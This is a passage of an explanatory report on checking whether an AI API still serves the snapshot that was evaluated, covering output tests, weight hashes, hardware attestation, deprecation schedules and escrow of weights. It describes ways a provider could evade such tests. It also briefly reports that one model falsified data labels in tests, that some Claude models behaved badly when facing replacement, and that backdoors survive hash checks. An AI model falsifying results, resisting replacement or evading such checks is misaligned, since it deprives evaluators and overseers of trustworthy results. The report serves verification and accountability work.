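| The test by Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The algebra questions did nearly as well as the log probabilities, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities is their lower price. The low price let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so it remains unclear how many of the suspected changes were real.

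The method requires log probabilities, which many providers don't offer. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. Anthropic's API didn't offer them in March 2025.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without them. They look for prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. A model gives each token *i* a score zᵢ, and at temperature τ its probability is

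pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

Suppose two tokens are tied and a small change to the weights raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50 to about 50.25 per cent, which would take a huge sample to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its odds become e¹⁰ (about 22,000) to 1, and the other token almost never appears. A prompt without a tie would not reveal such a small change, because at a low temperature the model gives the same token before and after it.

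The tester sends many short random prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and each later check needs only three new answers per prompt. In tests on nine small open models, this method achieved an accuracy of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 to reach 0.88.

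Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, showing that on January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. But most of the endpoints were cheap ones, and the method requires a low temperature and access to the first token the model produces. It probably won't work on GPT-6 Astra, because customers can't set that model's temperature.

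For agents, which are models that use software tools, a test can compare tool choices instead of text. *AgentProv* (2026) puts a model in fixed situations, records which tool it picks each time, and tests whether the proportions are the same at two endpoints.

### Collecting the reference sample in time

To check whether `heron-0310` still runs the original snapshot, a tester needs a reference sample of that snapshot's answers to compare with today's. Anyone can generate such a sample for an open-weight model at any time by downloading the weights. An outsider can collect one for Heron only through the API, and only before the developer replaces or retires the original snapshot.

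Saved passages are the most flexible reference because the tester can reuse them with several tests. The near-tie method needs more preparation because the tester must use the original model to find prompts that produce a tie. Prompts that produce a tie in one model are hardly more likely than others to produce one in a different model. Saving log probabilities is also worthwhile if the API returns them.

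Evaluators who test a snapshot before release need to collect a sample of its outputs during their few days of access to be able to check later whether the public version behaves the same way. Similarly, the student could use a sample from March 10 to detect changes to `heron-0310` since its release, but not to confirm that the developer released the snapshot it evaluated for the system card.

Heron's developer could fill this gap by publishing a reference sample from the evaluated snapshot with the card. Ten answers to each of 25 harmless prompts would be enough for a test like the one by Gao and colleagues. Readers would have to trust the developer to use the right snapshot, but they could then detect many later substitutions themselves.

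If the test prompts are public, a provider could adjust a new model version to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping a second set of prompts private and changing it over time. If answers to the public prompts stay the same while answers to the private ones shift, the provider may have adapted to the test.

### Harmless changes that look like a new model

These tests detect changes in an endpoint's output, which can have causes other than different weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the test by Gao and colleagues rejected a Mistral model served by the company Hugging Face. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell from 100 to 21 per cent.

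More serious changes can also occur while the weights stay the same. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks, and at their peak affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A tester who correctly noticed that the service had changed would have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic had replaced the snapshot.

Continuous monitoring can produce many false alarms. Hourly testing means 8,760 tests a year, and at a 5 per cent significance level about 438 of them would give a false alarm even if nothing changed. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. With this strict threshold, they found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints, which suggests that most changes in the `system_fingerprint` field don't indicate new weights.

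A tester can reduce false alarms by collecting the reference sample over several days and at different hours, so that it includes the endpoint's normal variation. Gao and colleagues allowed for differences in precision by rejecting an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the weights. Both precautions also make a test miss more of the small changes that matter.

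### Providers that try to avoid detection

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper version of a model. They trained several classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, and each was right about half the time, which is no better than chance. The test by Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit copies of three small models less than 20 per cent of the time. It did better on two larger models, but only when the copy produced most of the answers. When the copy produced a fifth of them, the test detected it no more often than it raised false alarms.

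These results are much worse than the median of 77.4 per cent that Gao and colleagues reported, partly because that median also covers 4-bit copies and watermarks, which change the text more. A single detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which changes it covers.

Cai and colleagues also describe a provider that recognises benchmark questions and sends only those to the genuine model. They conclude that no test based on text alone is reliable against a determined provider. Log probabilities are a stronger signal, but the provider can stop returning them.

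A substitution too subtle to detect often has little effect on average scores, but it could still change how often a model does something rare. An 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B solved 87.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, against 88.4 per cent for the original. Apollo found falsified data labels in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, and a version that falsified labels twice as often could give practically the same answers to everyday prompts.

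### What a published hash can prove

A provider can offer stronger evidence than its answers alone. The table compares four ways to do so.

| Method | What it proves | Whom an outsider must trust | Cost | Use with leading models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions that customers request by hash | Which version the host claims to run | The host | Storing old versions and keeping them ready to run | Replicate offers it for the models it hosts |
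| Hash of the weights, published at evaluation time | Whether a given file is the one that was hashed | The developer, to hash the weights it tested | Minutes of computing | Practical at any size |
| Attestation from secure hardware | Which weights and software produced an answer | The hardware's maker, and whoever inspected the software | 3 to 16 per cent in a small test | Available hardware, but little supporting infrastructure |
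| Zero-knowledge proof | That particular weights produced an answer | The developer, to identify the weights it tested | Over 40 minutes per token for a small model | Far too slow |

Replicate's hashes, the strongest identifiers in *Silent Updates*, let an evaluator return to an old version. But customers never see the files on Replicate's machines, so they still rely on the company to run the version they ask for.

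Before testing begins, Heron's developer computes a hash of the weights, and later prints it in the system card next to the results. An auditor who receives a file two years later can compare its hash with the printed one, so the developer can't pass off a better-behaved model as the original. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights. A machine that reads a gigabyte per second can hash 240 gigabytes in four minutes.

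Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical, so even saving the same weights in another format changes the hash. If the developer tests a 16-bit version and serves a 4-bit one, it should publish a hash for each and say which version produced the evaluation results. For claims about refusals, it should also publish hashes of the filter and system prompt.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose signed statements about a model's training and testing that include the hash of its file, so that nobody can attach them to another model. They caution that a matching hash doesn't mean a model is safe. A model trained to have a backdoor (harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger) will still match its own hash.

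It is harder to verify that the hashed model produced the answers a customer receives. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) suggests that providers attach a hash of the weights to each run, but a dishonest provider could run a cheaper model and attach the hash of the evaluated model. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) proposes a public registry of audited models, with cryptographic evidence that a prediction came from a registered model.

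### Repeating the calculation with the weights

An auditor who has a file that matches the hash can check the provider's answers directly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) relies on how most serving software picks tokens. The software adds random noise, determined by a seed, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With the weights, settings and seed, the auditor can repeat the calculation and check whether the provider's token has the highest total. If it doesn't, the auditor measures how far below the highest it was.

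When the provider is honest, more than 98 per cent of tokens match the auditor's exactly, and the others usually score only slightly below the auditor's choice. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly with 300 tokens of output. The provider only has to share the seed. The auditor can process a finished answer in one pass, which is several times faster than generating it.

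The auditor still has to decide how much variation is harmless. Karvonen and colleagues ran the model on every type of hardware they considered acceptable and set the limit from the results. For one model, allowing two types of graphics processor made it hard to tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. The method suits government institutes and other auditors that a developer trusts with its weights. Outsiders can use it on open-weight models, where a temperature of zero removes the need for a seed.

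### Attestation from secure hardware

Attestation lets people check an answer without having the weights. It uses a part of the processor that keeps a program and its data separate from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's operator can't alter them unnoticed. For Heron it could work as follows:

1. The developer loads the weights and the serving software into the protected area.
2. The system computes hashes of both.
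3. The hardware signs a report that contains the hashes and a new public key. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The software signs each answer with the private key that belongs to the public one.
5. The student checks both signatures and compares the hash of the weights with the one in the system card.

If everything matches, the answer came from the evaluated weights. A silent update would change the report no matter how similar the new model's answers were, so this check protects against deliberate concealment that output tests miss.

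The student has to trust the manufacturer's hardware and the software in the protected area. A program that secretly forwarded requests to another model could still produce valid signatures, so independent experts need to inspect the code and publish the hash of the version they approved. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation fails if the provider controls the whole system that issues and checks the reports. Attestation also doesn't cover a filter that runs outside the protected area, which matters for a claim about refusals.

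Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 processor running Llama 3 8B. With a single user, the protected version produced 99 tokens per second instead of 117. With 64 simultaneous requests, it produced 943 instead of 971, a loss of about 3 per cent, though the wait for the first token grew by 16 per cent. The small loss at high load is encouraging because providers usually serve many users at once. But leading models run on many processors together, and little can be inferred from a single-processor test about how much protecting the connections between processors would slow them down.

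The main obstacle in 2026 seems to be organisational. Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in May that the key-management systems for attesting AI models at commercial scale did not yet exist.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a two-stage audit that could use the same technology. If the developer also ran the evaluation on protected hardware, the signed report would connect the score to the weights, so the student would no longer have to trust the developer to publish the right hash.

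### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to show which model produced an answer, so the student doesn't have to trust hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them, much as a hash does. It then sends the student an answer and a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the student's prompt. The student can check the proof without learning the weights, and the developer can't feasibly construct a valid proof for a different model. The student still has to know that the commitment is to the weights the developer evaluated.

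Producing such proofs takes enormous computing power. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove one token from a model with 7 billion weights. That is more than 200,000 times as long as the H100 took to generate a token in the attestation test. Another system needed 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, or more than 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

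The technology has improved quickly. Gao and colleagues mention a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights, about a hundredth of the size. A developer could reduce the work by proving a few randomly chosen tokens instead of every answer. Even so, proofs still require far too much computation for routine use with a leading model, and attestation is the more realistic option for now.

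### Identity without access

Suppose Heron's developer had published a hash of the early snapshot that the outside laboratory tested on February 12. The hash would identify the snapshot exactly, but the student still couldn't send the snapshot a request, because nobody can recover the weights from a hash. Similarly, if the developer retires `heron-0310`, the attestation signatures on the student's saved answers remain valid, but the student can't get new signed answers.

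If someone keeps a copy of the weights, for instance in escrow, an auditor can use the hash to confirm that the copy is the snapshot the developer tested.

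## Rerunning an evaluation after the model is withdrawn

Developers typically withdraw recent commercial models from their APIs between one and two years after release, so a dispute about a published result can easily continue after the model is no longer available.

### From notice to shutdown

The deprecation notice includes a shutdown date and a recommended replacement. The model works normally until that date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The retirement dates Anthropic announced in 2026 were all 60 to 62 days after the notice, so customers can't count on more than the minimum.

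OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model and three months for specialised variants and image models, while preview models may get only about two weeks. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it cited neither reason for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

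Google's schedule is harder to predict. On September 18, 2026, Google said that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on November 2 and began sending that model's requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements.

New users lose access first, and people who want to check an old result are often new users. Google's statement of September 18 also limited the 2.5 models to people who had already used them, 74 days before the rerouting of 2.5 Pro began. On its cloud platform, Google blocks new access one month before a model retires. Amazon Bedrock closes a model to new customers when its final "legacy" period begins. Existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using the model, according to AWS's *Model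 lifecycle (Legacy)*. An evaluator who expects to need a model again can guard against this by sending it a small request every week or so.

### How long models stay public

A model's public lifetime is the number of days from its release to its shutdown. GPT-5, for example, came out on August 7, 2025 and is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, which would give it a public lifetime of 491 days. The table lists the public lifetimes of ten models, calculated from the companies' own dates.

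| Model | Release | End of access through the developer's API | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 13, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 730 + 38 = 768 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 365 + 275 = 640 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 365 + 167 = 532 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 365 + 139 = 504 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 365 + 126 = 491 |
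| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 365 + 116 = 481 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 365 + 62 = 427 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 365 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 142 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 63 |

The release dates given here for most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are the dates in their names, which can be a few days off. Claude 3 Haiku has March 7, 2024 in its name, but AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives the model's launch date as March 13.

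The median of the ten is 486 days, or about 16 months. The ten are examples, not a random sample, and Google's newest models pull the figure down. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon in October as its most capable model. Seven weeks later, it announced that from December 15 requests to Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon. An evaluator who got access to Argon on the first day and spent ten weeks on the evaluation would finish on a different model, possibly without noticing.

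### Why providers retire models

Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Google said it limited access to the 2.5 models to keep enough capacity for existing users and new applications. OpenAI said a round of shutdowns in 2026 was meant to improve reliability and simplify model selection, according to an email that a user copied into *Deprecation notice*, a post on the company's developer forum.

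Some invented but plausible prices show where the money goes. Suppose Heron takes up 240 gigabytes and needs eight processors that rent for $2 an hour each. Storing the weights at two cents per gigabyte per month costs about $58 a year. Keeping one copy ready to answer at any time costs

8 × $2 × 8,760 hours = $140,160 a year,

even if nobody sends it a request. Ten retired models of this size would cost ten times as much, and their processors couldn't serve newer models in the meantime.

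A rerun doesn't need the model to be available all year. Loading Heron for one day on eight processors, at $2 an hour each, would cost $384. Staff would also have to get the old weights working with current software and maintain the safeguards, which could easily cost more than the processors. Even so, the expense is a much better reason for ending public access than for refusing an occasional rerun.

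### Codex and the studies that depended on it

Researchers first ran into this problem on a large scale with Codex, a family of OpenAI models that wrote code. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would end access to the models. After researchers protested, OpenAI agreed to keep them available to researchers it approved.

Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce a study by Ahmed and colleagues, which tested whether models summarise code better when the prompt includes three extra kinds of information about it. Most of the experiments, including those that measured how much each kind of information helped, used a Codex model, `code-davinci-002`, and can't be repeated now that the model has been withdrawn. Angermeir and colleagues could repeat only a comparison on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they had to guess the exact version because the original paper didn't give it.

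Angermeir and colleagues ran that comparison 30 times. For PHP, the method had originally scored 19.99, but the new runs centred on 16.8. For both PHP and Python, the method did worse than the simpler prompts it had beaten in the original evaluation. They suspected that a newer GPT-3.5 Turbo needed different prompts. That may be right, but without the original models nobody can tell whether the method stopped working or never worked as well as the paper reported.

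By the most detailed count, missing models affected five of the 18 studies in the reproduction attempt. Six studies had incomplete files, six had problems with the versions of other software, and five had faulty code. Three of the 13 studies that couldn't be run properly had missing models, but each of those three also had at least one other recorded fault. Restoring OpenAI's old models would therefore probably not have been enough to make any of the 13 run properly.

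Poor archiving is easier to repair than a missing model. Angermeir and colleagues repaired several studies by installing older software or rewriting missing code. They might have repaired more if they had asked the original researchers for help, which they deliberately avoided, but they could do nothing about a retired model. They made their attempts only about a year after the studies appeared, and anyone who tries later will find that more of the models are unavailable.

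### Keeping the weights, running them and letting outsiders in

An outsider can test a retired model only if the developer has kept the weights, can still run them and allows the outsider to send requests. Developers' promises about old models often cover only some of these conditions.

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models that see significant use inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of older models to researchers, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and safety, since some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic now also interviews models before retiring them and keeps the transcripts with the weights.

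This promise is valuable for reruns because deleting weights is the one step that can't be undone, but it doesn't cover many of the snapshots behind published results. If Heron's developer made the same promise, it would have to keep `heron-0310` but could delete the helpful-only version and the early snapshot that the outside laboratory tested in February, unless its own staff used them heavily. The promise would also end if the company closed, which is one argument for having an outside holder keep a copy.

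Even if the weights are kept, the model may not run as it used to, because the original filters, system prompt and serving software may be gone. The interface also changes. Anthropic removed the temperature setting in API version 2026-10-21, which returns an error for requests that include it. To repeat a test that used a temperature of zero on an older Claude model, an evaluator has to use an earlier version of the API, for as long as Anthropic supports one.

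Anthropic has gone furthest with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026 but kept available to paying users of claude.ai and, on request, through the API. Anthropic writes in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant these requests liberally. It chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of the model and found it interesting to study, and it hasn't promised the same for other models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, left Anthropic's API on February 19, 2026. Anthropic has promised to preserve its weights but has announced no comparable way for outsiders to use them.

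OpenAI's and Google's retirement pages contain no comparable promise to keep weights. Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a shutdown as turning a model off completely, but does not specify whether the weights are kept. Either company may well keep its old weights anyway. OpenAI tells customers that they may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and it could hardly offer that if it routinely deleted the weights.

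### Using another host

The easiest way to rerun an evaluation after the developer withdraws the model is through a cloud company that still serves it. Amazon Bedrock, for example, sets its own retirement dates for most models, often months later than the developer's.

| Model | Developer's API ended | Bedrock's end date | Extra days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, most regions | April 20, 2026 | September 10, 2026 | 143 |
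| Claude 3 Haiku, Canada | April 20, 2026 | November 27, 2026 | 221 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Canada | July 21, 2025 | November 27, 2026 | 494 |
| Cohere's Command R | September 15, 2025 | August 19, 2026 | 338 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2026 | January 8, 2027 | 156 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 | April 8, 2027 | 129 |

The 143 days that *Silent Updates* gives for Claude 3 Haiku are therefore correct for most regions but not all. After September 10, the model was still available in Canada, Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo. Claude 3 Sonnet remained available in Canada for 16 months after Anthropic withdrew it. An evaluator whose usual region returns an error should check the others.

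A company can also retire the same model on different dates in different products. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it in the API, where it is due to remain available for 335 days longer (OpenAI, 2026). A user reported on Google's developer forum that Google's cloud platform listed a retirement date of October 20, 2026, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while the Gemini API listed none (*Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*).

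A rerun on another host can support a published result. If Claude Opus 4.1 still gets the score on its system card when it runs on Bedrock, the score was probably right. A different score is harder to interpret, because the host's filters or numerical precision may have caused it. Evaluators can reduce this doubt by comparing the two services during the notice period, while both are running. Suppose the student sends the 500 requests to `heron-0310` through both the developer's API and a cloud host, and gets 428 refusals from the API and 425 from the host. A year later, when only the host is left, the student has good reason to believe that the host's refusal rates reflect the original model. If the host had returned only 390 refusals, the student would know not to use it for reruns.

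Bedrock may become less useful as a fallback. Models added to Bedrock on or after September 7, 2026 have a final legacy period of either six months or 45 days. AWS's *Model lifecycle* makes an exception for GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's retirement terms, so an evaluator can't expect Bedrock to keep that model after OpenAI retires it.

### Asking for access

Once every host has dropped a closed model, usually only its developer can provide the exact weights. Anthropic accepts requests for access to Opus 3. OpenAI refers customers who want dedicated capacity to its sales team, which suits a business better than a student with a single research question. Amazon also allows customers to make private arrangements with a model's developer after the model's end date.

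The request should name the snapshot and ask for the original system prompt, filters and settings, because a developer that still has the weights may run them behind newer safeguards. If the evaluator saved a reference sample of the model's answers while it was public, comparing them with new answers will show whether the restored model behaves as it used to. A rerun under these conditions is nearly as good as one done before the model was withdrawn, and it can include questions nobody thought of at the time.

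The main weakness is that the developer can refuse a request. It may also learn what the evaluator wants to test and grant the requests least likely to embarrass it. Successful reruns of retired models could then give too favourable a picture of the original system cards, even if each rerun was done properly. Developers could answer this suspicion by publishing how many requests they receive and their reasons for each refusal.

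### Rescoring saved answers

Evaluators who saved the model's full answers can regrade them without anyone's permission, which is the right way to settle an argument about grading. Suppose Heron's developer has retired `heron-0310`, and a critic objects that the student counted some answers as refusals because they began with an apology, even though they went on to give the dangerous instructions. The student rereads the 428 refusals and finds 20 such answers. The corrected refusal rate is 408 out of the 470 requests that reached the model, or 87 per cent instead of 91.

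The student can't tell from the same files whether `heron-0310` would have refused these requests in French or after a long friendly conversation. An evaluator also can't tell from saved answers whether the provider served the wrong model, unless the answers came with a signature or the evaluator has a reliable reference sample to compare them with.

A single saved run also gives little evidence of how much the results vary. Angermeir and colleagues repeated one test 30 times with the same prompts, asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to look for security flaws in code. The share of its warnings that were correct ranged from 50 to 82 per cent. The original paper had reported 75 per cent, within that range. Someone with only the answers from one run could check the 75 per cent but wouldn't know that the next run might produce 50. Evaluators can solve this by saving several answers to each question before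 the model is withdrawn.

Developers also withdraw the models used as graders. Anthropic was due to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5, its grader for the Opus 4.6 transcripts, from its API on November 30, 2026. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service, including its graders, to shut down the same day. An evaluator who has to switch graders should first have the new one mark a few hundred answers that the old one has already marked. If the two disagree on 5 per cent of them, a three-point change in the final score may be due to the new grader rather than the model being evaluated.

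### Keeping an open-weight model for comparison

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it after a provider withdraws it, as with Llama 3.1 405B, which Bedrock stopped serving on July 7, 2026. Evaluators can therefore use an open-weight model to check their methods. They give it the same test as the closed model while both are available, and record the open model's hash and precision.

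Suppose the student's June test included an open-weight model, which refused 70 per cent of the requests. In 2028, after `heron-0310` has gone, another laboratory gives the test to Heron's successor and gets 80 per cent. Compared with the old 91 per cent, that looks like a drop of 11 points. But the laboratory also tests the open-weight model, which now scores 62 per cent. Its weights haven't changed, so the eight-point fall must come mainly from the method, perhaps from stricter grading. In symbols, if *O* is the open model's score and *H* the closed model's, the corrected change is

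(H₂₀₂₈ − H₂₀₂₆) − (O₂₀₂₈ − O₂₀₂₆) = (80 − 91) − (62 − 70) = −3 points,

which could easily be chance.

The correction assumes that the new method lowers both models' scores by the same amount. This may be wrong if, for example, the stricter grader penalises a style of refusal that only one of them uses. Using several open-weight models would make the estimate more reliable, especially if their original scores were close to Heron's.

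If the open-weight model scores 70 per cent again in 2028, the method has probably stayed the same, and the old figure for Heron becomes a little more believable. The comparison still can't show how `heron-0310` would have answered a new request. It also works only if somebody can keep running the open model for years. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, more than most university groups can easily load. A model with 8 billion weights needs only 16 gigabytes and fits on a single processor, so it would be the better choice for most evaluators.

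## Storing evaluated snapshots in escrow

Outsiders who want to test a retired closed model mostly depend on the developer's goodwill. Escrow would reduce that dependence. The developer would deposit the snapshot with a third party, which would allow access to it only under conditions agreed in advance.

Research on language needs something like escrow. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, extracted the models used in 74,029 papers published since 2018. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 7,067 used at least one that had been shut down by June 2026, and in 1,348 of them every closed model had been shut down. An archive would help only some of these papers, because just 14 per cent of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. Dong and colleagues want each paper to include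 a plan for repeating the work after its models are retired. Researchers who use a closed model can't promise much in such a plan unless somebody keeps the weights.

### Proposals so far

Nobody seems to have published a complete scheme for keeping evaluated snapshots in escrow, with a holder, conditions for opening and a budget. The LessWrong post *Safety cases we can check together* comes closest. It proposes that the developer include a hash of each deployed snapshot in the model's ID and record the system card's evaluations on secure hardware, with full transcripts and an attestation. The developer would then put a copy with the same hash into escrow, on terms it has committed to beforehand. The student could match the hash in Heron's system card to the ones in the API and the archive. But the plan covers only deployed snapshots, so the student still couldn't get access to Heron's helpful-only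 version or the early snapshot from February.

Other proposals give outsiders weights or keys for different reasons. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a trust that would supply training data and check that developers use nothing else. The trust would give a hash of the final weights to the cloud company that runs the model, and in one variant the trust has an encrypted copy of the weights. According to the proposal, the trust can do little if only the developer has the weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body controls the key needed to run them elsewhere. The lock is meant to prevent unauthorised releases, but it could also secure weights held in escrow. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* would have developers submit checkpoints to outside evaluators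 during training and log them with a national regulator, though a log entry alone wouldn't preserve a checkpoint.

Lawmakers have mostly focused on preserving documents. Ku and Siddiqui (2026) point out in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. Neither rule requires the model to remain usable. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar gap. It would have required developers to keep their safety protocol for as long as a model was available, plus five years. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a government register of information about models. Such a register could usefully record each snapshot's hash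 and who holds the deposit, but somebody would still have to store the weights.

### What to deposit

Rerunning an evaluation takes more than the model's weights, so an escrow holder should receive everything needed in one package. One of the better-documented archives belongs to a small project that adapted a speech recognition model to three Kenyan languages. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) reports that each archive file contains the weights, the model's configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Anyone with the file and a compatible version of the NeMo software can restore the model. The team also recorded the prompt, the decoding mode, the program that starts the model and a checksum, but these records are scattered across several private storage systems.

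The opposite mistake is to keep everything except the weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a study of how to audit companies that train models for others, has an archive of 1,689 source files. The archive also lists paths and hashes for 172 large files of weights and training state, but doesn't include those files. Readers can inspect the recorded decisions and recalculate the summaries, but they can't repeat all the audits.

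For Heron, a full deposit would look like this.

| Item | Why a rerun needs it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of `heron-0310`, with configuration and tokenizer | Nothing runs without them | Theft |
| Helpful-only snapshot of February 9 | It produced the cyberattack score of 61 | The most dangerous item to store |
| Early snapshot of February 12 | The outside laboratory tested it | It reveals something about how training progressed |
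| System prompt, filters and settings | They affect the answers that users get | Attackers could study the filters |
| Serving software | Rounding and formatting depend on it | It needs compatible processors |
| Test questions, tools and grading instructions | They turn answers into a score | Some questions are confidential or dangerous |

Investigators of accidents and attacks would want still more. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists routing settings, logs, records of the tools an agent used and the documents it could search. Many of these change constantly, so the developer has to copy them at the time of the test. A test that lets the model search the live web is especially hard to repeat. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that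 Anthropic avoided this problem in one evaluation by using a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents. A developer could include such an index in the deposit.

Sometimes the developer can't deposit everything. For example, if Heron's developer used another company's model to grade the answers, it doesn't have that model's weights to deposit. It could instead deposit a few hundred graded answers for testing a replacement grader.

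A sensible rule is to deposit every snapshot that the system card reports a result from. Most of the thirty training checkpoints produced no published result, so the developer doesn't need to deposit them all. It can also leave out the extra files needed to continue training, which are often several times larger than the weights.

### Who should hold it

The developer could keep the snapshot under a seal that an auditor checks. This avoids moving the weights, and the developer already has the hardware and staff to run the model. But the developer could still delay a rerun or lose the file. A commercial escrow agent would be more independent and is used to enforcing contracts, but it would probably have to rent processors and hire staff to run a large model.

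A government body could offer secure buildings and vetted staff, but developers might worry that other parts of the government would want to use the weights, particularly those of a helpful-only version. A well-funded independent institute would be less threatening, if one existed. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* proposes a network of research institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding, to test models. An institute equipped for that could also rerun evaluations on deposited snapshots. Finding a holder that everyone accepts may be hard, however. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, argue that outside audits are often impractical because of their cost and the difficulty of agreeing on a third party.

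No single holder has to be fully trusted if several share the key. The developer encrypts the weights and splits the key into three parts, for itself, an institute and a regulator, so that any two can open the deposit together. If each acts independently and has a probability *p* of doing something, the chance that at least two of them do it is

3p² − 2p³.

Suppose access to a snapshot requires two of three parts, each kept by a different holder. If each holder is able and willing to answer a legitimate request 95 per cent of the time, at least two will answer in 99.3 per cent of cases. The developer can't block a rerun alone. If a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing any one part in a given year, the chance of stealing at least two is about 0.03 per cent. The risk could be higher, because the same criminal group or software fault could affect all three holders.

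*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses split keys for a different kind of escrow, in which China's government would hold the identities of people who run AI agents. It accepts that splitting the key protects best against abuse, but institutions then have to manage and replace keys together, and too few of them may respond to a legitimate request. It also warns that the key holders may not be independent in practice if the state appoints them all. In Heron's case, the institute should therefore not depend on either the developer or the regulator for most of its funding.

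### What opens the deposit

The most obvious reason to grant access to an escrowed snapshot is a disputed result. Suppose that in 2028, after `heron-0310` has retired, a critic disputes the finding that it refused 92 per cent of the harmful requests. The holder could require the critic to identify the published result, give evidence against it, and show that no public host still offers the snapshot. A small panel would then decide whether to grant access. The developer could comment but shouldn't have a veto.

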